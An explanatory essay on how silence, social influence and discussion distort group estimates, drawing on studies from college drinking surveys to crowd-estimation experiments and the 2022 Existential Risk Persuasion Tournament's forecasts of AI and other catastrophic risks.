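In the classic study of pluralistic ignorance, Prentice and Miller (1993) asked students from all four college years how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Schroeder and Prentice recount in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (1998) that the students rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. In a representative sample, they must be wrong about the average student, because students cannot on average be less comfortable than the average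 student.

They make the mistake because they judge themselves and others by different evidence. A student at a party knows her own misgivings about drinking, but she sees only that everyone else is holding a drink, and they see the same of her. In an earlier study by Perkins and Berkowitz, almost two thirds of students endorsed a moderate statement about drinking and fewer than 20 percent endorsed a more permissive one, but over 60 percent thought a permissive statement best described the campus.

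Prentice and Miller also found that the error could change what people privately believed. Over time, male students' own attitudes shifted toward those they wrongly attributed to the average student.

The Society Pages, a sociology website, raises the objection that students may understate their own drinking in surveys, in which case their impression of their peers could be closer to the truth than their peers' answers. Answers to the NLP survey may also differ from what respondents believe. Michael and colleagues describe them as something between belief and signaling, and suspect that some of the enthusiasm for other fields was wishful thinking.

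If the problem is a false impression, correcting it should help. Schroeder and Prentice tested this on 452 first-year students at Princeton, who attended one of two kinds of discussion in their second week on campus. One group learned that students overestimate one another's comfort with drinking and discussed why, while the other discussed making responsible decisions. Four to six months later, a subsample filled in another questionnaire, and students from the first group reported drinking significantly less than the others. Drinking was again self-reported, and students who have learned that heavy drinking is less popular than it looks may be more willing to report moderation.

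Such errors also occur off campus. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* cites a survey of more than six thousand American adults, 80 to 90 percent of whom underestimated public support for climate policy.

### How silence feeds on itself

Pluralistic ignorance describes a state of opinion at one moment. The West German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a process that can produce and worsen it. AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence*, a university reference page, traces her theory to the 1965 West German election. For months the two main parties were about level in the polls, while more and more people expected the Christian Democrats to win, which they did after a late swing.

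Noelle-Neumann argued in 1974 that people fear isolation and constantly gauge which opinions are gaining ground. In her account, those who feel they are on the losing side talk less about politics, so their side appears weaker than it is. That discourages more of its supporters and draws undecided people to the other side. To measure willingness to speak, she asked people to imagine a long train journey with a stranger who held a given view and say whether they would discuss it.

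The spiral of silence can occur even when the quiet side is not a real minority. If 83 percent of NLP researchers doubted that scaling would solve everything but guessed that nearly half of their colleagues believed it, some of the doubters may have kept quiet because they overestimated how many colleagues disagreed with them. The survey had no question about who had kept quiet, so this is a guess.

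Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018), in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. People who thought others shared their political opinion were more willing to express it, with a correlation of 0.10. If half of a population feels supported and half speaks up, this correlation means that 55 percent of those who feel supported speak, against 45 percent of those who feel outnumbered. The effect was about as strong online as offline. It was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbors about issues that affected their own lives. In the same example, that means 67 percent against 33.

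The average effect is therefore small, though the researchers call it stronger and more robust than scholars had thought. It also covers only one step of the process. In the theory, one side becomes louder and the other quieter over time, but Matthes writes in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* that few studies have tested this. He surveyed the same people three times about unemployment and found that changes in the perceived climate of opinion accompanied changes in their willingness to speak, in line with the theory.

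### Ten experts, two opinions

Silence can skew a panel's estimate. In a hypothetical panel of ten experts judging the probability of a disaster, four privately think it is 30 percent and six think it is 5 percent, so their mean estimate is 15 percent. If three of the four worried experts say nothing, the mean of the seven stated estimates is 8.6 percent.

The bias can just as well run the other way. In a group where worry is the respectable opinion, three of the six calm experts might keep quiet, and the estimates the group hears would average 19.3 percent.

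| Who speaks | Mean of the estimates heard | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 15% | 5% |
| All but three of the worried four | 8.6% | 5% |
| All but three of the calm six | 19.3% | 30% |

Taking the median protects the panel in one case but does great damage in the other, because the silence of three calm experts reverses the majority.

How much silence should one expect? If a share $w$ of the panel is worried, and worried and calm members speak with probabilities $s$ and $t$, then the worried share of the voices heard is roughly

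$$\frac{ws}{ws + (1-w)t}$$

With $w = 0.4$ and the average effect from the meta-analysis ($s = 0.45$, $t = 0.55$), worried members make up about 35 percent of the voices instead of 40, and the mean heard is 13.8 percent. With the strongest effect ($s = 0.33$, $t = 0.67$), the mean heard is 11.2 percent. A drop from 15 to 8.6 percent therefore requires far more silence than political surveys usually find. The effect may be different in a workplace where a boss or a funder is listening, which these studies did not measure.

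Silence distorts the final estimate if the panel relies on what people say in the meeting. If a clerk collects written estimates from all ten experts beforehand, the mean is still 15 percent. Written estimates collected after the meeting may also be distorted, because the discussion can change the experts' own views. Suppose each expert hears the 8.6 percent and moves halfway toward it. The worried four go to about 19 percent and the calm six to about 7, and the private mean falls from 15 to 11.8. Had all ten spoken and everyone moved halfway toward 15, the mean would have stayed at 15. In the first case, the experts would be doing what Prentice and Miller's male students did, adjusting their own views to a majority they had imagined or exaggerated.

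In that case, the meeting did harm if 15 was closer to the truth than 11.8, but nobody can check this for a disaster that has not happened.

### Predicting one's peers in 2025

Experts sometimes judge one another's opinions accurately. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated how likely such minds were to exist by 2040, then predicted the median answer of their own group of experts. Part of their pay depended on how accurate these predictions were.

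| Group | Members | Average prediction | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The philosophers and scientists were within two points. The digital minds researchers were off by less than nine, which could easily be chance. The AI researchers and policy experts underestimated their peers by 18 points, which is unlikely to be chance, while the seven forecasters overestimated theirs by 15 points.

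The accurate groups may have been partly lucky. Four of the five groups predicted between 30 and 33 percent, although their actual medians ranged from 15 to 50 percent. This would happen if people guessed a similar number whoever their peers were, and some groups' actual medians happened to be near it.

Caviola and Saad cautiously suggest two possible explanations for the underestimates. Professional pressure may keep people from voicing short timelines, which would be a case of silence producing pluralistic ignorance. Alternatively, people with short timelines may have been more likely to take part, and participants may not have allowed for this when they predicted the results. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It found no reliable link between how accurately participants predicted their colleagues' views and their other answers. Only four of about 50 correlations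 were statistically significant, when two or three would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Experts can also overestimate how worried their colleagues are. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters overestimated the level of risk that others would assign to AI.

### Speaking up at AI companies

Researchers at AI companies have ordinary reasons to keep quiet in public. They may hold shares in their employer, have signed confidentiality agreements, and depend on colleagues who would take criticism personally. If those who worry most are also the most reluctant to speak, outsiders will underestimate how worried researchers are.

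Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, broke with this in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post on X that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and had not resigned, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

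The record gives little support for reading this as a hidden opinion finally coming into view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had estimated the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk had gone as high as 20. Hubinger's number was in line with Amodei's, so stating it did not put him in an obvious minority at work. The surprise was among the public, whom Axios describes as discovering that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. This is a case of outsiders misjudging a profession, whereas pluralistic ignorance involves members of a group misjudging one another.

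At such a company, the pressure may even be against voicing low estimates of the risk. If the leadership speaks of a 25 percent chance of disaster, an employee who privately thinks it is one in a thousand may find it easier to say nothing. Speaking openly also drew criticism outside the company, where many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for fear marketing, as Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at 2 trillion dollars.

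An open letter, such as the one employees published in July 2026, makes speaking up easier because nobody has to go first alone. But the number of signatures is a poor measure of opinion, since people who did not sign may disagree with the letter, fear for their jobs or dislike one sentence in it.

Public statements like these do not show that anyone had misjudged opinion inside the companies beforehand. They come from people who chose to speak, and a few prominent voices can make their view seem more common than it is. In an experiment reported in *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?*, Zerback and Fawzi (2016) found that a relatively small number of online opinions considerably changed people's estimates of public support for evicting violent immigrants. After a post with 110 million views, many readers probably think Coxon's view is more common among AI researchers than they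 did before, whether or not it is.

Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The "we" makes this a claim about his colleagues' beliefs. The surveyed NLP researchers misjudged their colleagues' beliefs about scaling but were roughly right about their beliefs on AGI. A company could check Hubinger's claim with an anonymous questionnaire that asks each employee for a probability of that outcome and a guess at the median of the others' answers. It would have to do this before the next resignation, because the resignation would influence any answers collected afterwards.

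## Discussion that beat the average: a crowd estimating quantities

In most of the experiments on numerical estimates described so far, groups that talked did no better than the average of their members' separate guesses. An audience at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires did much better in September 2015, in an experiment that Navajas and colleagues describe in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. The gain depended on how the researchers combined the groups' answers.

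### One minute in groups of five

One of the researchers, Mariano Sigman, ran the experiment from the stage with 5,180 people, who wrote their answers on paper. He asked eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in meters, and allowed 20 seconds for each. People sitting near one another then formed groups of five, with a sixth person who only wrote down what the group decided. The groups had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

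Most of the comparisons use the 280 groups, with 1,400 members, that had complete answers from everybody.

| Estimates averaged | Compared with the average of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One group's answer | 5 initial estimates | No reliable difference |
| Two groups' answers | 10 initial estimates | No reliable difference |
| Three groups' answers | 15 initial estimates | More accurate |
| Four groups' answers | All 1,400 initial estimates | 49 percent less error |
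| Five revised estimates from five different groups | All initial estimates in the auditorium | More accurate |

Discussion also improved people's individual estimates, which had 31 percent less error afterward than before. Averaging these revised estimates generally gave an even better result than averaging the groups' agreed answers, though this varied with the question.

In Buenos Aires, a single group's estimate was no better than the average its members would have produced without meeting. Discussion had a clear advantage only when the researchers averaged the estimates of several groups that had not talked to one another.

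### Why one group was not enough

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares. Discussion seems to have reduced the shared error. Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first estimates, although the difference was only modestly significant. Opinions also became more alike within each group while the groups moved further apart, so relying on any one group's answer was risky.

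An invented example shows how these changes can offset each other. Suppose people's guesses are on average 10 units too low and have a variance of 400. The average of five independent guesses then has a variance of 400/5 = 80 and an expected squared error of 10² + 80 = 180. Suppose a minute's talk reduces the shared bias to 6 units but leaves the groups' answers with a variance of 144. One group's answer then has an expected squared error of 6² + 144, which is also 180.

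| Groups | People | Squared error, average of initial guesses | Squared error, average of groups' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 10 | 140 | 108 |
| 4 | 20 | 120 | 72 |
| 280 | 1,400 | 100 | 37 |

The squared error of the average initial guess cannot fall below 100, however many people contribute, because their shared bias remains. Averaging the estimates of four groups after discussion is enough to get below 100.

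The same arithmetic explains why revised estimates have less error when they come from different groups. Suppose that after the discussion, members' private guesses vary around their group's answer with a variance of 40. The average of five such guesses from one group has an expected squared error of 36 + 144 + 40/5, or 188, because the guesses share their group's error. The average of five guesses from five different groups has an expected squared error of 36 + 184/5, or about 73. In the real data, revised estimates drawn from different groups had 26 percent less error on average than the same number drawn from the same groups.

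The groups in Buenos Aires therefore moved apart and became more accurate on average, as the rational account of juries pooling evidence allows.

### What the groups did with their minute

People may improve simply because they think about a question twice, but on the four questions that nobody discussed, the error of the average fell by less than 3 percent from the first estimates to the second.

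The groups might also have combined their numbers by some rule, without giving reasons. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven such rules, including taking the median, following the most confident member and giving more weight to people who changed their minds least. The real groups' answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the seven rules.

The researchers then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 20 groups of five students and asked them afterwards how they had reached agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average rating of 7.7. They gave averaging their estimates a rating between 3.5 and 5.0, depending on the question. These ratings may overstate how much the students reasoned, since people may prefer to remember themselves as reasoning. The average of four laboratory groups' answers was more accurate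 than the average of all 5,180 initial estimates from Buenos Aires, so the first result was probably not peculiar to that event.

The psychologist Tom Stafford finds the result compelling but raises some doubts in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*. He notes that one minute is not long for a five-person discussion, and that a live event gives little insight into what the groups did. He would like to see another team repeat the study.

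Some reported p-values are as small as 10⁻⁹⁶, but the researchers calculated them over 1,000 random draws from the same 280 groups, so the values partly reflect the number of draws. The groups discussed only four questions, although the researchers report that the main findings hold for each question separately. There could have been as many as 946 groups, and the 280 with complete answers may have been more attentive than the rest. However, most comparisons were with the same people's initial estimates, so attentiveness alone would not explain the gain from talking.

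These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Hastie and colleagues, whose Chicago teams gained little from exchanging reasons. In Buenos Aires, too, a single group gained little, and the Chicago instructions discouraged students from guessing outside the range of their team's earlier guesses.

### Seeing other people's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues ran an earlier experiment in which people could see one another's estimates but not discuss them (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Switzerland, such as its population density and the number of murders in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in sessions of 12, and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the average of the group's last estimates, everyone's estimates from all earlier rounds, or nothing, depending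 on the question. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with one another.

A few wild guesses distorted the ordinary average. The true population density was 184 people per square kilometer, but the average first guess was 2,644. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, while their ordinary mean is 505. For the population density, the geometric mean was 132.

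When students saw others' estimates, their own became much more alike, but the collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Even so, their confidence rose compared with that of students who did not see others' estimates.

Lorenz and colleagues' conclusion that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds may be too strong. By the averaging identity, if the variance of the estimates falls and the error of their average stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. Farrell's (2011) reanalysis confirmed that they had. The groups were about as accurate as they would have been without the information.

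This convergence can mislead anyone who uses the spread of opinions to judge how certain a group is. The four engineers who guessed 2, 6, 10 and 18 percent might say 8.5, 8.8, 9.2 and 9.5 after seeing one another's numbers. Their average is still 9 percent, but a client would now reasonably conclude that the answer lies between 8.5 and 9.5 percent, a range that excludes the true value of 8.

Lorenz and colleagues scored each set of estimates by how close the truth lay to the middle of the ranking. With 12 estimates, the score is 6 if the truth lies between the sixth and seventh, and 0 if it lies outside the whole range. Seeing others' estimates lowered the score by about one point. The researchers expect herding to be worse on questions with no predefined correct answer.

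### Who moves whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, showed that exchanging estimates can make a group's average more accurate, depending on who sees whose. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as estimating the number of candies in a jar. Some participants joined networks of 40, in which they saw the average estimate of their connections and could revise their own twice. In equal networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in centralized networks one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. A control group revised its estimates without seeing anyone else's.

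Becker's doctoral thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), reports that the spread of opinions in the equal networks fell by 43 percent, as one would expect from the Zurich experiment. But the error of the average also fell, by 10 percent, and that of the median by 12 percent. The control group's average and median did not improve significantly.

The explanation relies on a model by DeGroot (1974), in which a person revises an estimate $x_i$ to

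$$x_i' = \alpha_i x_i + (1-\alpha_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average estimate of the people that person $i$ can see, and $\alpha_i$ measures how firmly person $i$ sticks to the original estimate. Suppose three people guess 95, 75 and 60 when the true value is 100, for an average of 76.7. If each sees the average of the other two and moves halfway toward it, the group average stays at 76.7. If the person who guessed 95 moves only a tenth of the way while the others still move halfway, it rises to 80.3. Someone who hardly moves has more influence on the group because the others move further toward that person's estimate than that person moves toward theirs.

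In the experiment, people who were more accurate at the start changed their estimates less, even after Becker controlled for their estimates usually being closer to their neighbors'. Accurate people therefore had more influence on the group's estimate, although nobody knew who they were.

In the centralized networks, the group moved toward the central person's estimate, whether or not it was right. The error of the group's average fell by 43 percent when that estimate was on the same side of the average as the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it was on the opposite side. Over all the trials, accuracy did not reliably improve.

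Becker thinks the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size seen in the equal networks. A positive but modest effect would reconcile the two results. Exchanging numbers would then help slightly as long as no one dominates, but it would still make a group look more certain than it should.

### When one voice dominates

A meeting with open discussion resembles a centralized network, because someone persuasive or talkative can sway everyone else. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, use this resemblance to explain why discussion does better than exchanging numbers in some experiments and worse in others. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the dominant person is effectively a random member. Domination will then probably help if more than half of the members' estimates lie on the same side of the group's average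 as the truth, and probably hurt if fewer than half do.

Suppose five people estimate the cost of a repair at $10, $12, $14, $16 and $48, which average $20. The person who said $12 talks the most and gets 40 percent of the influence instead of 20, leaving the others with 15 percent each. This lowers the group's average to $18. If the repair really costs $15, the error shrinks from $5 to $3. If it costs $30, the error grows from $10 to $12. Four of the five estimates are below $20, so the group's average would also have fallen if any of the other three low estimators had dominated.

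The rule is an approximation, because a speaker on the right side can be so extreme and so influential that the group overshoots the truth and ends up less accurate. Becker and colleagues conclude that exchanging numbers has a fairly stable effect on accuracy, while the effect of open discussion depends on how the first estimates are distributed. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and similarly concluded that the structure of a network does not by itself determine whether influence helps.

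### What people know before they talk

In Bauer and Haret's formal model, discussion can depend just as much on where it starts. Group members share facts instead of numbers, and only those who disagree with the majority speak. The model's general result covers very large groups in which each person starts with an odd number of facts, drawn at random.

Suppose there are 100 facts, 60 for the better option and 40 for the worse one. A vote before any discussion is almost certain to choose the better option. Then the minority reveals all 40 facts for the worse one. What happens next depends on how much each person knew at the start:

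- With fewer than 40 facts each, nobody can hold enough facts for the better option to outweigh the 40 now in the open. Everyone switches to the worse option, and the discussion ends there.
- With between 41 and about 65 facts each, the majority switches to the worse option, but some supporters of the better one hold out. They are now the minority, so they reveal their facts, and the group switches back.
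- With about 69 or more facts each, the majority keeps the better option throughout.

In the first case, discussion turns a correct majority into unanimous support for the wrong option. In the middle case, the group does well only if the discussion continues for a second round. Bauer and Haret therefore recommend letting people reply as often as necessary. They concede that the first case may be more realistic, because people seldom look into a question thoroughly before forming an opinion.

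Surprisingly, in their simulations, a group whose members know little at the start does better if the facts supporting the better option are somewhat harder to find than the other facts. Supporters of the better option are then in the minority from the beginning, and the dissenters are the ones who speak.

This model uses no human data, and its members cannot reject a fact or hide one strategically. A chair could prevent the harm by asking everyone for facts on both sides, which is also a sensible remedy for hidden profiles.

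### Delphi and IDEA

Some procedures for consulting experts try to keep what discussion adds while limiting the ways it goes wrong. The Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, avoids face-to-face meetings. Experts answer separately, see the others' anonymous answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. The IDEA procedure, which some AI risk researchers use, adds a discussion:

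1. Each expert studies the question and writes down an estimate alone.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names.
3. The experts discuss their reasons, without having to agree.
4. Each expert writes down a new estimate alone.
5. The facilitator averages the new estimates.

The experiments support several of these steps. People in Buenos Aires made individual estimates before their groups talked, and their private estimates afterwards were generally more useful than the answers the groups had agreed on. Anonymity should reduce the pressure to conform. In a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, described in Becker's thesis, people who could see one another conformed more than people who exchanged information anonymously.

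Becker and colleagues regard early laboratory versions of Delphi as comparable to exchanging numerical estimates, so the gains in the equal networks are indirect evidence for Delphi. Gustafson and colleagues (1973) found that estimates made after group discussion were more accurate than those of independent individuals, but the individuals had only one try. The discussion groups' extra tries probably explain little of the difference, because repeated tries without outside information improved estimates by about 3 percent or less in both the Buenos Aires and the network experiments.

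The second step could sometimes be a mistake. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learn their colleagues' preferences early pay less attention to the facts that come up later. A facilitator could instead collect the first estimates, ask for facts, and show the estimates only at the end. The Buenos Aires result also suggests splitting a large panel into several groups that do not talk to one another. Twenty experts could form four groups of five, and the facilitator would average all their final estimates.

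Such procedures are easiest to test on questions that can be settled. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), researchers used an interactive structured procedure to collect judgments on 100 claims from early research on the pandemic. These forecasts can be scored by repeating the studies to see whether the claims hold up. Geopolitical forecasts can also be scored, and Navajas and colleagues cite the Good Judgment Project's 2014 study of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, by Mellers and colleagues, as evidence that online discussion can make estimates more accurate.

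### Conditions that questions about AI catastrophe lack

Navajas and colleagues limit their claim to general-knowledge questions, where it is easy to judge whether a group's answer is correct. Someone who remembers that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as an 80-story building gives the others a claim they can compare with what they know. Parts of the argument about AI catastrophe can also be checked, such as how a current system behaved in a test. But a group has no similar way to check a claim about how a far more capable system would behave, so persuasiveness may count for more.

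Experts can easily write down estimates of AI risk before a meeting, but those estimates may not be independent, because many have read one another's published probabilities for years. Their first estimates may therefore be more like the second- or third-round estimates in Zurich, although nobody knows how much the experts have influenced one another.

Groups that are separate on paper can also have correlated errors. In the invented example above, four groups had a squared error of 72, compared with 100 for an unlimited crowd of independent people. If the groups' errors had a correlation of 0.5, for example because their members had all relied on the same few essays, the squared error would rise to 126, which is worse than the crowd's. A correlation of that size is plausible because the pool of experts is small and many of them know one another.

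Most of all, these questions lack feedback. A single discussion can help without it, as it did for the audience in Buenos Aires, but feedback could teach people how far to trust their own estimates. The equal networks improved because accurate people revised less than others. In a panel on AI catastrophe, the people who refuse to revise their estimates may be well informed or merely stubborn, and there are no past catastrophes to check those estimates against.

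A panel also can't tell in advance whether a dominant speaker would help. Suppose nine experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 percent and one puts it at 41 percent, for an average of 5 percent. If the evidence supports a figure below 5 percent, nine of the ten are on the right side of the average, and the group's estimate will probably improve if any one of them dominates. If the evidence supports a higher figure, the estimate will get worse if one of the nine dominates. To know which case applies, the panel would already need to know roughly what the evidence supports.

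## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued online about how likely humanity is to die out by 2100. They will get no useful feedback on their forecasts for decades. The organizers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change one another's forecasts. The economist Ezra Karger ran the tournament with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who had earlier tested Janis's reading of history, and others at the Forecasting Research Institute.

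Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he and Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey of such risks and found only scattered estimates, such as those in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. For their own survey they recruited superforecasters and roughly as many experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate and long-run risk in general. (The Institute's summaries count 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its breakdown of the experts by field, with 32 on AI, adds up to 80.)

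### Alone, among their own kind, then mixed

Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams and let everyone revise. Next, they merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together and could revise again. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and wrote more than five million words.

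This order follows much of the advice from the experiments on estimation, since everyone committed to a number before talking. The tournament also combined two conditions from the polarization research. Superforecasters talking only to superforecasters resemble the single-city groups in Colorado, and the merged teams resemble the mixed groups of a Deliberative Poll.

All participants answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events. The organizers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Neither is the same as existential catastrophe, which also includes an unrecoverable collapse.

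Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. The recruitment form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, therefore advertised a contest in both accuracy and the persuasiveness of people's reasons. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, the organizers rewarded arguments that persuaded other participants, accurate forecasts of intermediate steps such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correct guesses about what other people would forecast.

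Tournament researchers call that last method reciprocal scoring. A forecaster who expects her peers to reason well can predict their forecasts only by working out where the evidence points, so her score may stand in for accuracy that nobody can measure yet. But if her peers share an error, the method rewards her for predicting that error.

### The forecasts

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The expert forecasts in the first three rows come from specialists in the risk concerned, and those in the last two come from all the experts.

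| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004 percent, so experts were not more alarmed about every risk. Karger points out that past impacts give forecasters a base rate for asteroids, which they lack for AI. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 summary of the results, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so people's general outlook still seems to have mattered.

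The exact values of these small percentages are not very reliable. In a parallel survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. In the opinion of an Institute employee, the tournament's participants would be less sensitive to the wording.

The two groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. Superforecasters expected advanced AI, which the organizers defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2060, and the experts expected it in 2046. Superforecasters expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, and the experts by 2038. The groups disagreed sharply about AI's consequences. The AI experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent.

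In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked superforecasters to suppose that human-level AI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.38 to 1 percent, still a third of the experts' figure. So the superforecasters' doubts about when powerful AI would arrive explain only part of the gap between the two groups.

### How little anyone moved

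The organizers had expected discussion to bring the groups' views closer together. Avital Morris, in a post written with the Institute, recalls that on the questions where participants differed most, such as extinction from AI, they were almost as far apart at the end as at the start. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the working paper on the results, reports "minimal convergence of beliefs". According to the Institute's announcement, few minds changed even among the most active participants, who had money to gain by persuading others.

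Small concessions would have been easy to see. If superforecasters at 0.38 percent and experts at 3 percent had each moved a tenth of the way toward the other, the superforecasters' estimate would have risen by about two thirds, to 0.64 percent, and the ratio between the two estimates would have fallen from about eight to about four.

The Institute's summaries give the final medians but not the median at each stage, and they describe how forecasts moved only in words. Karger says too few people forecast the nearer-term questions at the start to allow a comparison with the end, which he calls a flaw in the design. In its one later check, in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most did not.

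If the median forecasts barely moved during the tournament, its discussions can be compared with simply combining the first estimates, even though nobody knows the right probabilities. Combining those estimates without any discussion would have produced nearly the same medians, so four months of argument cannot have made them much more or less accurate. Individual forecasts may still have moved in opposite directions and canceled out, and participants may have failed to use facts that some of them had.

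### When nobody will check

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain the deadlock by the long wait for feedback. They write that it would be puzzling for neither side to move the other if participants were ideal Bayesians weighing faint clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people with ordinary limits look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the risk of embarrassment is lower.

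If humanity survives to 2100, that will barely distinguish a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 3 percent from one who put it at 0.38 percent. The first gave survival a probability of 97 percent and the second 99.62 percent, so survival would favor the second by a factor of only 1.03. The outcome of a more ordinary question can be much stronger evidence. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent, so the result favored the experts by a factor of nearly four.

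Karger and colleagues support their explanation by noting that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Strong proponents will naturally give high long-range forecasts, so the more informative finding is that their short-range ones were unremarkable. This fits the idea that people forecast more carefully when they expect feedback. It fits equally well with a sincere belief, held by many people worried about AI, that AI will look normal for some years and then become dangerous. The pattern also concerns only one side. Superforecasters who doubted the danger had just as little reason to worry about their forecasts being checked in 2100, so if people are less careful about distant forecasts, the superforecasters may have been too.

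### Guessing what the others thought

The organizers paid participants to predict one another's forecasts, so they have a record of what people believed and what they thought others believed. Kennedy's advisers never supplied such a record. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated the other participants' long-range AI forecasts.

The worried forecasters overestimated how much their peers shared their worry. The Princeton students made the opposite mistake, thinking they were more uneasy about drinking than everyone else. People commonly use their own opinion as a clue to other people's, which is sensible if they have little else to go on, but it leads anyone well above the middle of a group to guess too high.

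The same habit complicates another result. The Institute's announcement reported that participants who were best at predicting the others' forecasts also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This pattern could arise even if the low estimates were no more accurate. Suppose five forecasters privately estimate 0.1, 0.4, 1, 5 and 20 percent, and each guesses that the group's median lies halfway between his or her own figure and the true median of 1 percent. Their guesses miss by 0.45, 0.3, 0, 2 and 9.5 points. The most worried forecaster is the worst at predicting the group, whether or not he or she is right about AI.

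The error could get in the way of persuasion. Alexander quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent advances were hype. He was therefore unprepared to argue against that view.

### The accuracy check of 2025

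Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The questions covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. Four of the outcomes concerned progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that occurred, as summarized in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

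| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

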